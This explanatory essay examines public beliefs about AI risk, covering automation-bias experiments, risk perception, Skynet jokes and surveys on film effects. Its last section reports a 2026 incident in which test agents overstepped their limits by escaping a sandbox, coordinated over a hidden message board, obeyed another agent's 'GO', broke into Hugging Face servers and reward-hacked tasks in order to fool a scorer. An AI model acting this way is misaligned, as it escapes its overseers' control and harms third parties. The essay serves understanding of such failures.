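# Public Misconceptions About AI Risk: Skynet Jokes and Unsafe Delegation

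## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

A common claim in debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is that people picture the danger as a machine uprising like those in films, joke about it, and then hand their work to AI systems without checking the results. If this is right, people pay the least attention to the most immediate harms.

An incident in February 2026 illustrates the contrast. Summer Yue, who researches how to keep very capable AI systems safe at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or running commands, as well as answering questions. Yue told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her messages anyway. Her post about it had close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.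 Her explanation, reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, was that she had grown overconfident after weeks of success on a small test inbox. Because Yue is an expert, her case cannot show what the public fears, but it does show that someone can think about misbehaving AI for a living and still trust an assistant with too much after a few good weeks.

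### Two claims in one

The common claim combines two statements that can be true or false separately. The first is that lay people think of AI risk mainly as takeover risk, the risk that AI systems act against people and escape human control, with outcomes as severe as human extinction. The second is that people give too little weight to the harm from trusting AI systems too much and using them carelessly. Someone who dreads a takeover, for example, might still check every chatbot answer.

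The two statements also need different evidence. What people say they fear depends a good deal on how a pollster asks. A prompted question, which names the risk, can draw a worried answer from someone who would never have raised the subject, whereas an open question lets people name their own worries. Neglect is harder to establish because "too little weight" implies a standard for how much is enough. To set that standard, an observer has to know how often the system errs at the task, how much harm the errors do, and whether anyone would catch them.

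Some critics also propose the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from present harms. This causal claim needs its own evidence, because a person can fear catastrophe and overlook present harms without the first causing the second.

Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise do or make. Most delegation is harmless. It becomes unsafe when an error is likely and harmful and nobody would catch it in time. If a chatbot suggests a bad dinner menu, the mistake does little harm. But letting it write the formulas in a payroll spreadsheet is unsafe if it often gets such formulas wrong and someone pays wages from the result without checking it.

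Over-trust means relying on a system more than its reliability in a particular task warrants. The definition is specific to the task because a chatbot may deserve trust as a translator but very little as a source of legal citations. A person can over-trust a system without delegating unsafely, for instance when a colleague checks the output afterwards.

Automation bias is a narrower idea, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the term more broadly for over-reliance on automated systems in general, which makes it nearly a synonym for over-trust. Research on automation bias began decades before chatbots and comes largely from aviation. Conti and Romeo (2025) review what it implies about people who now make decisions together with AI.

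### The flight-simulation experiment

Researchers divide the errors caused by automation bias into two types. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error is following a system's wrong advice even though contrary evidence was available.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Eighty undergraduates worked one at a time at a simplified flight simulator. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research programme. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol for the aircraft lined up with a moving target, which demanded the most constant attention. Meanwhile the student watched a set of gauges and a map, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft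 passed a marked point. There were 100 such events across eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

Half the students had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and told them what to do. The other half had only the gauges and the map. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Then they made the aid fail twelve times. On six events it gave no message, so a student who waited for one would make an omission error. On six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and obeying it counted as a commission error.

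Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, or 3 percent, while students with the aid missed 2.44, or 41 percent. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of six bad instructions, or 65 percent. Only one of them made none of these commission errors, and 23 percent made all six. The omission result, for missed events, is easier to interpret because the unaided students faced the same events and caught nearly all of them, so general inattention cannot be the cause. The commission errors have no such comparison group because the unaided students had no instructions from an aid to obey.

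Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press article that includes an interview with Skitka, treated these figures as a warning for cockpit design and left out the overall score. The aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. If a mistake on one of those twelve did more than roughly 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have done better without the aid.

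Overestimating the aid does not explain why the students relied on it either. It announced 94 percent of events, but they estimated 81 percent, and they were about as pessimistic about its instructions. Their beliefs did help explain who erred. Students who thought that the aid gave more faulty instructions obeyed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. (Skitka interprets this the opposite way, but the students were estimating failures, so the negative sign means that those who expected more failures erred less.) The causation may also run the other way, since students who check the aid will notice more faults. Commission errors correlated more strongly, at 0.66, with the feeling that the aid had relieved the student of responsibility.

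A second experiment tested remedies with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction or showing the word "Verify" next to each one. Teaching students about the two errors and how to avoid them reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors.

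Undergraduates earning course credit have little at stake, but professional pilots did no better in related trials that Aviation Today described. During simulated flights, the pilots received a false message reporting an engine fire. They had been told beforehand about five other indicators of a fire that they could check. Almost all of them shut the engine down anyway, and then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. How much people say they trust a machine can be a poor guide to how they use it, which is a problem for any argument based on polls.

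### Complacency, and the opposite mistake

Complacency means assuming that all is well and failing to monitor the system. Automation bias means giving too much weight to the system's output, and it can persist even after a person looks at the evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* distinguishes a weak form, in which users follow the system without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the system anyway. The weak form is close to complacency and may be considered negligent. A person may also look directly at the contrary reading without taking it in, which falls between the two forms.

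The flight-simulation experiment recorded which button each student pressed but not what the student had looked at first, so it could not distinguish people who never looked at the evidence from people who saw it and believed the machine. The difference matters because putting the evidence where nobody can overlook it should help the first group but do little for the second.

People also err by trusting algorithms too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes studies in which participants tied their pay to the future predictions of either a statistical algorithm or a human forecaster. According to the abstract, those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. People lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. This leads to worse forecasts when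 the algorithm is better. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use forecasting algorithms, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors.

Studies differ on whether the typical person trusts algorithms too much or too little. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people generally prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and they group older findings by subject. In those findings, people relied on their friends over a recommender system for books, films and jokes. People who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation of an operation more often than a computer's.

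The aversion experiments show that people are put off an algorithm when they see it make a mistake. The students at the flight simulator could have seen the aid's mistakes only by checking the gauges, and many apparently did not. A chatbot's wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one, so its users may seldom notice the mistakes that would put them off. On this reading, over-trust and aversion are compatible, and the same person can move from one to the other within hours.

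### Why some risks feel larger than others

Automation researchers study how people use machines they already have. An older question in psychology is why people worry about some dangers more than others, and two answers to it are relevant to films and spreadsheets.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on a range of characteristics. Two factors accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. Two lay groups ranked it the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it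 twentieth and motor vehicles first.

Lay judgments of risk followed dread most closely, and the experts' judgments followed annual deaths. Lay people were considering things that a death toll leaves out, such as whether the people exposed to a hazard had any choice about it, so Slovic did not conclude that the public was simply wrong.

A film villain that exterminates humanity scores about as high on dread as anything can, and it is also unfamiliar. An unchecked spreadsheet scores low on nearly every dread characteristic, since the user chose it, could in principle control it, and will not die of it. On Slovic's account, it should cause little worry even if the mistakes in such spreadsheets add up to a large sum. A hidden error in an AI-written formula is both new and hard to observe, which should increase worry, but unfamiliarity affected people's judgments of risk less than dread did.

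The other answer is availability, which Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973) defined as judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. In one of their studies, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. The same mechanism can distort judgments of danger. The Read the Sequences essay *Availability* recounts a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many.

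Tversky and Kahneman extended the idea to films. They wrote that many people must have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seems more probable after a film that vividly portrays one, but none of their ten experiments tested this. They also suggested that a compelling scenario makes it harder to imagine others, especially ones that end differently. If they were right, a film about a robot villain should make a robot uprising seem more probable and make it harder to imagine less dramatic scenarios, including ones in which AI systems escape human control without any robots.

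Spreadsheet errors are hard to recall, because people can't remember the ones they never noticed and the ones they did notice make poor stories. Past experience may also mislead people. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study in which flood plain managers treated the floods they had recently lived through as the upper limit of what to worry about. A user who has seen only small AI errors may likewise assume that larger ones aren't worth worrying about.

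The two accounts differ on the effect of publicity. Suppose a newspaper runs a memorable story about a company ruined by a faulty spreadsheet. On Tversky and Kahneman's account, readers would worry more about spreadsheets for a while. On Slovic's, they would worry only slightly more, because the hazard is still controllable, voluntary and not fatal. Neither account bears on whether an AI takeover is likely, since a film can make an event seem more likely even if it was likely all along.

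### Four explanations of unsafe delegation

When an unchecked error does harm, observers tend to reach for the explanation that the user was naive. There are at least three others, and a simple inequality helps to keep them apart. Let *p* be the chance that a given output contains a serious error, *d* the chance that a check would catch it, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

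*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an assistant makes a serious error in one output out of fifty, and a check catches four out of five of these errors. If an error takes an hour to fix, the check is worth about one minute of the user's time, but if it takes a forty-hour week, the check is worth about 38 minutes.

People may misjudge the risk by underestimating *p* or *L*, as the common claim usually assumes. This explanation would gain support if users underestimated a system's error rate and checked more after learning the true rate. The flight-simulation experiment is evidence against a simple version of it, because the students thought the aid was worse than it was and still followed it. But Skitka and her colleagues suspected a subtler misjudgment, in which people defer to a computer because they see it as an authority smarter than they are.

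Attention may fade with repetition. In this case, *d* drops while the user's opinion of the system stays the same, because the user checks less carefully the hundredth time than the first. AI agents are an obvious place to look for this because many issue permission prompts, which are requests that a person approve an action before the agent takes it. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many similar prompts. If it occurs, the same person should catch errors early in a session, miss them later, and do better again when there are fewer prompts. If users approve the first prompt with as little scrutiny as the fiftieth, fatigue is not the explanation.

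People may skip checks because checking seems more trouble than it is worth. Skitka and her colleagues leaned towards a version of this explanation when they wrote that "Most people will take the road of least cognitive effort." Checking also takes time, and an employee who spends an afternoon verifying a report may be protecting a client from a loss rather than themselves. Even a check that is worthwhile on average can feel wasted because, with the numbers above, it finds nothing at least 49 times out of 50. Under this explanation, people already know that the system makes mistakes. They would check more if checking got easier, say because the source was one click away, or if they bore the penalty for an error, even if their opinion of the system stayed the same.

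The reliance may also be mostly reasonable, because the system is usually right and the inequality does not hold for the true numbers. A good policy would then still let an occasional error through. It would support this explanation if people who use the system do better overall than people who do not, and if they check more when the stakes rise or when the system is working outside its strengths. The students at the flight simulator pass the first test but do poorly on the second, since they could have caught each bad instruction by looking at gauges they knew to be infallible.

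Incident reports alone cannot confirm or rule out this last explanation. They record the errors that got through, but not the times someone relied on the same system without checking and was right to do so. To judge whether the reliance was reasonable, researchers need to count those times too, or run an experiment in which they set the error rate themselves.

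## The Terminator and the Skynet joke

When people imagine a machine uprising, they usually have in mind James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984). Arnold Schwarzenegger plays the title character, a cyborg that travels from the future to kill Sarah Connor before she gives birth to the leader of the human resistance. The cyborg serves Skynet, a military computer network that started a nuclear war and then set out to exterminate the survivors. People now use "Skynet", often as a joke, as shorthand for any AI that might turn on people.

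### How Skynet gets its power

The first film covers the origin of the war in a few lines of dialogue. Kyle Reese, the soldier sent back by the resistance to protect Connor, tells her about defence network computers that were "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all", according to Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes*. A fourth draft of the script from 20 April 1983, hosted by the fan site Movie Script Stuff, has the same words but only one computer. Reese adds that the system got smart, saw all people, not just the enemy, as a threat, and decided on extermination in a microsecond. Later he tells a police psychologist that a company called Cyberdyne Systems built it for SAC-NORAD, according to Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)*. SAC-NORAD combines the names of two real commands, one in charge of American nuclear bombers and missiles and the other of North American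 air defence.

Cameron's earlier treatment for *The Terminator*, from July 1982, already had people handing command of the bombers and missiles to a computer "entrusted with that grave responsibility". The computer wants to be rid of "the folly that was Man" and to create real order. By April 1983, Cameron had changed its motive from contempt to a judgment that people were a threat.

In *Terminator 2* (1991), a captured and reprogrammed Terminator explains that the military put Cyberdyne computers in its stealth bombers and flew them without crews, with a perfect record. Congress then funded Skynet, which went online on 4 August 1997. "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense," the Terminator says, in lines that skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, transcribes. Skynet learned quickly and became self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panicked and tried to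 shut it down, and it fought back. It attacked Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people died, according to the Associated Press article *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026).

Both films begin with unsafe delegation. People give a system a decision with the highest possible stakes because it did well at a different job, and they keep no check that could work in time. Skynet decides in a microsecond, too fast for anyone to veto, and it turns against its operators when they try to switch it off. Summer Yue made a far smaller version of the first mistake when she trusted a system with her inbox because it had done well at a different job.

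The Skynet story only partly resembles everyday AI use. Skynet's operators had removed the opportunity to check its decisions, so their mistake was not automation bias. Someone who pastes an AI-written formula into a payroll spreadsheet can still check it but doesn't.

### How the plot became a punchline

The jokes tend to keep the killer machine but leave out the people who put it in charge. In *Terminator Forever* (2 January 2009), the screenwriter John August congratulated the National Film Registry, the US list of films worth preserving, on adding *The Terminator*. He joked that once Skynet is defeated, people will look back at the film and realise they should have known. August has people failing to heed a warning, but he doesn't hint that they also connected Skynet to the missiles.

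A later example concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. Kellman and Bahr quote a Reddit user who announced that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name. Lavender recommends targets, and the Israeli military says its analysts work with senior officers to examine these recommendations independently. The obvious worry is that they approve the list because a computer produced it. The Reddit user may have had this in mind, but calling Lavender "Skynet" doesn't express it.

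Even people discussing the plot can overlook that humans delegated decisions to Skynet. In March 2021 the podcast *The Weeds* played a clip from *Terminator 2*, which according to skluug was the one about removing human decisions from strategic defence. The host, Matt Yglesias, asked whether this was "for real". His guest, the journalist Kelsey Piper, replied that AI risk doesn't look much like *Terminator*, and described robots that develop a deep loathing for humanity and come with their guns. skluug also notes that a Vox article rejecting the comparison wrongly said that people in the film built Skynet to slaughter people. Kellman and Bahr quote the line about human decisions, but say that Skynet sends an army of cyborgs back in time, when in the first film it sends one.

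Military officials have used the films more carefully. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, used the phrase "the Terminator conundrum" for technology that can make life-or-death decisions and carry them out before people have agreed on the rules. Despite its name, the conundrum is about delegation. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, who was struck by how often the films came up in debates on autonomous weapons. He wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if Cameron had never made the films.

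Cameron has made remarks similar to Selva's. In 2023 he told the Canadian broadcaster CTV that the weaponisation of AI was the biggest danger because it leaves no way to de-escalate, and in a 2024 video he called the Skynet problem "an actual thing". After an OpenAI model broke into another company's servers, people named 22 July 2026 "Skynet Day".

These examples show that the joke can lose the delegation, but not how often it does. Nobody seems to have counted.

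### What joking may do

A person who jokes about Skynet may find the idea absurd, or may be worried and not want to say so. The political scientist Charli Carpenter suggests a third possibility in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, based on her study of debates on weapons policy. She writes that silly science-fiction metaphors make arguments less tense and help specialists who disagree about serious matters feel that they belong to the same group. These specialists joke during a serious discussion, so their jokes are hardly a sign that they have dismissed the subject.

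Outside such circles, humour might get people to listen to a warning but also make it easier for them to ignore. Robin Nabi and colleagues studied comic routines about social issues in 2007. They proposed that people follow a funny message closely and argue with it less, but then dismiss it as only a joke when they form an opinion, which the researchers called message discounting. If this applies to Skynet, someone could know the plot well without ever asking whether anything like it might happen. The researchers also suggested that the discounting might fade while the content stays in memory, so a joke could persuade people later.

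Peter McGraw and colleagues reported in 2012 that people find severe misfortunes funnier when they are distant and mild mishaps funnier when they are close. Human extinction is a severe misfortune, so on this account Skynet is funny because it seems far off or imaginary, and the jokes should become less funny as the danger seems closer. "Skynet Day" does not fit this account easily because the jokes came right after a real break-in, although most of the people making them had lost nothing in it.

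No published study appears to have tested either idea on jokes about AI. A simple test would show people the same facts about an AI incident with and without a Skynet joke, then ask how likely and how serious they think a repeat would be. Without such a test, the joke's popularity is weak evidence that people don't take the risk seriously. Even if people who joke about the risk tend to be indifferent to it, they may have been indifferent before they started joking.

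### Whether the films change what people believe

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. Asked which images they associated with AI in entertainment, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527, or 43 percent, chose killer robots. Asked what they thought AI can do, only 228, or 19 percent, ticked taking over the world, while 624 ticked replacing human jobs and 532 ticked running surveillance on people. Evidently, many people associate AI in entertainment with killer robots but don't think AI can take over the world.

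The researchers found that people who named entertainment as a source of information about AI were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to say that it could replace jobs or run surveillance, with odds about 1.39 times as high in each case. If films drove out everyday concerns, we would expect these people to be less likely to mention them.

Among the 455 respondents who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically, 24 percent believed that AI could take over the world, compared with 19 percent of the 175 who did not think so. Nader and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.005, but the counts in their table give a p-value of about 0.19. This means a gap at least this large would turn up roughly one time in five even if there were no link between the two beliefs.

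People who found the portrayals realistic were also less likely to say that AI could replace jobs (54 percent versus 69 percent) or run surveillance (45 percent versus 59 percent). Believing the films may distract people from more ordinary harms. But this group was also more optimistic about AI (83 percent versus 64 percent of those who took a side), so perhaps they liked it more. The survey was done only once, so it cannot show whether fiction shaped people's beliefs or their beliefs made the fiction seem plausible. It also took place before ChatGPT, and it measured what people thought AI could do rather than what they worried about.

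Before the survey, the team showed clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups of students and university staff. Only one participant called a doomsday realistic. This person thought a system that is very smart in one way and extremely stupid in another would wreck the world by accident while trying to optimise some product, a scenario unlike the one in the films.

An experiment can separate a film's effect from its audience's tastes better than a survey can. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young published one in 2018 on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. They describe it in an article for Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their opinions of these weapons, and varied whether the questions called them "killer robots". They also asked which hit films and series from a list people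 had seen. Half the sample got the film questions first, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds when they answered the questions about weapons.

Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they got the film questions first, but this was true only of the most devoted viewers. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. In an earlier survey, support for banning the weapons was also the same whether or not the question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", and Carpenter concluded that people are frightened by the weapons themselves rather than the label.

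The experiment measured the effect of a reminder, which may be small if nearly everyone thinks of the Terminator anyway. It could not measure how the films affected people who first saw them decades ago. The researchers also could not assign people to watch science fiction all their lives, so the devoted viewers may have differed from other people in other ways. The result may not apply to takeover risk, because a weapon that people deploy to kill is a different danger from a system that escapes human control.

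Images may matter more when they match the words around them. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 2021 experiment that paired pictures with short texts. Some participants saw menacing AI from films, including Skynet, and others saw friendly helper robots. The text presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the menacing pictures with the Pandora's box text, and highest among those who got the friendly pictures with the progress text. In a separate panel survey, Brewer's team found that science-fiction viewing predicted changes in support for AI only under certain conditions, and that news use and conversations about technology also mattered. If a picture mainly reinforces the text beside it, an image of the Terminator should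 have more effect above a frightening article than above a cheerful one.

A whole story may also affect people more than a picture or a label. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, none of them about AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but, contrary to conventional wisdom, did not reduce their trust in politics. A film's effect is therefore easy to misjudge from its plot. Films can also make people less afraid of machines, or at least be associated with less fear. *Optimus Primed* cites a study in which people who remembered more robots from films, particularly humanlike ones they felt sympathy for, were less anxious about robots.

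Fiction may shape how people picture AI more than it shapes their opinions of it. In an experiment for a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev found that changing how a text framed AI had almost no effect on what people thought of it. But participants' answers suggested that they based their understanding of AI partly on threatening computers and killer robots from entertainment.

### Two complaints about the same films

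Some critics think the films make people fear the wrong thing. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that American defence officials use *Terminator* references to explain what AI could do in war. These references may mask the practical uses that will affect conflict sooner, such as data processing, analysis and decision support. A list of recommended targets looks like office work, so people may not recognise the danger as they would with a Terminator. An official who compares a new system with the film will find no robot and no self-awareness, and may conclude that the system is safe even if staff approve whatever it recommends. Slovic's findings on dread also suggest that people would worry little about such a dull hazard.

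This complaint is right about the public only if the films make people worry less about ordinary harms. The Texas survey gives it mixed support at best, since more than twice as many respondents said AI could replace jobs or run surveillance as said it could take over the world. The complaint may hold better for officials, whom the survey did not study.

Other critics think the films make people dismiss a real danger. skluug quotes Piper's explanation that people who picture hateful robots and a time traveller will naturally find AI risk ridiculous. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* describes a participant in a focus group on AI in health care who first came across AI in Schwarzenegger's films and thought it belonged to "a fantasy world". One person's memory proves little about the public, but it shows that someone can see a frightening film about AI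 without coming to fear AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wrote a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence. He argued that a film is not evidence about the future, because a writer invented its events to make a good story. But once a film has started the conversation, people tend to treat it as the standard case and discuss how far reality will depart from it. The silliness of The Terminator is therefore no evidence of safety either, since a system could escape human control without resembling a time-travelling cyborg. In 2018 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject.

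skluug thinks that this annoyance has gone too far. The basic worry is that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals, and that is also the premise of the films. Skynet doesn't act from hatred. It attacks because people threaten it, which is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. This is a fair reading of the finished films, although Cameron's 1982 treatment is closer to the hateful machine that Piper described. skluug also warns that an audience will suspect evasion if an expert says the danger is nothing like *Terminator* and then describes machines killing everyone.

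Films can also help a cause. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out around the time that asteroid detection won political support. But astronomers had recently watched a comet hit Jupiter, so it is hard to tell how much the films contributed.

Experts are also divided over what people get wrong. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of AI to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from it. One named the belief that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans, and another named the belief that catastrophe is impossible. A third objected to the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many movies. A fourth said that people overlook slow harms to society, such as fake news and rising inequality. Field published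 only a selection of the answers, so we can't tell how many experts held each view. Only about one in ten of those invited responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

Field suggests that cartoonish versions of the risk, like *Terminator*, may help to explain why even many AI experts don't know the technical arguments. Some 63 percent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew the idea better were somewhat less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who were already worried may have been more likely to read about it. Short readings on AI risk hardly changed anyone's views, which suggests that ignorance of the arguments isn't the main reason for doubt, though a few minutes is not much time to change a professional's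 mind.

The survey also found that 35 percent of the experts agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", while one respondent named this belief as the top misconception. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet's operators learn that they can't just turn it off, but the joke usually leaves that out too.

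## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) was testing got out of a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. This was the break-in behind "Skynet Day". Both companies have published detailed accounts, so it is possible to separate what the agents did by themselves from what people had done to enable it.

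### From the test to Hugging Face's servers

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an agent must exploit a security flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer known as a flag. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, played a smaller part.

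The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each to work separately. But they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when an agent in training could not find a file it needed and left a note on the service asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board. Agents also found security flaws in the service that let them get online. Early in July they overloaded the service and it broke down. OpenAI's staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had got back online and set up a new message board.

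Some agents then searched Hugging Face for material about the test. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet and used them, along with flaws in the company's systems, to run commands on dozens of its servers between 11 and 13 July. They got from one foothold to administrator-level access in several parts of its network in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of an AI system that sorts through security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked the company and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. Its staff had tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from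 an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents misusing credentials inside OpenAI's network. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply that it was the source of the break-in.

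In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own network, but by then the break-in at Hugging Face had been over for six days and Hugging Face had already announced it.

### What the agents damaged, and what they wanted

The agents gained extensive access but did fairly little with it. According to the later Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar test. They also read some search query records. In its technical report, OpenAI adds that they downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and staff messaging platform. Hugging Face found no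 tampering with the public models it hosts, but it had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, and its staff worked around the clock. The agents also used accounts on four other services. On 19 July they took administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that simulates the command without running it. Most of its roughly 17,600 actions failed.

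Hugging Face concluded that the agents had come to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, and they disagreed. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they found the agents already knew how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. The agents had reasoned that the automated scorer might fail them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

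They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had found the flag, so the operation did not improve their scores.

Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI later found that its training had encouraged this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took over the machine to change the time and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common as training went on.

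Some agents read the message board, reasoned that the hacking was unethical and left. Another paused after reasoning that Hugging Face was not the target it had been given. Then a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Its earlier judgment had been right, and the agent that posted "GO" had no authority over it. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust such instructions.

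### The decisions people made

OpenAI's own accounts show how much people contributed to the break-in:

- OpenAI weakened the models' safeguards on purpose. It made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do.
- It let the test environment reach a service that was connected to the internet, and gave many separate runs the same login for it.
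- It set tasks that may be impossible and gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.
- It did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. A chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read it in much of its other work.
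- Its staff saw warning signs and let the testing go on. One team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board and probing the network, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- It restarted the tests on 7 July, when the leaders in charge of the response still did not understand what the message board meant.

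OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini points out. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI told the agents to stay inside the test environment.

These decisions amount to unsafe delegation, because OpenAI gave agents a task in which a serious error was plausible and nobody was in a position to catch one in time. The case differs from the usual picture of over-trust in that OpenAI ran the test because it suspected the models might be dangerous, but trusted the environment around them too much. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten compared this to locking an expert lockpicker in a room full of practice locks and being surprised when he picks the one on the door.

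Misjudged risk fits best of the four explanations for unsafe delegation. On 27 June the responders looked into the alert and found its source, so their attention had not faded, but they underestimated what the evidence meant. The cost of computing power may partly explain the missing monitors. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. But OpenAI also explains in the paper that it had concentrated its monitors on the work it considered riskiest, which again suggests that it misjudged where the risk was.

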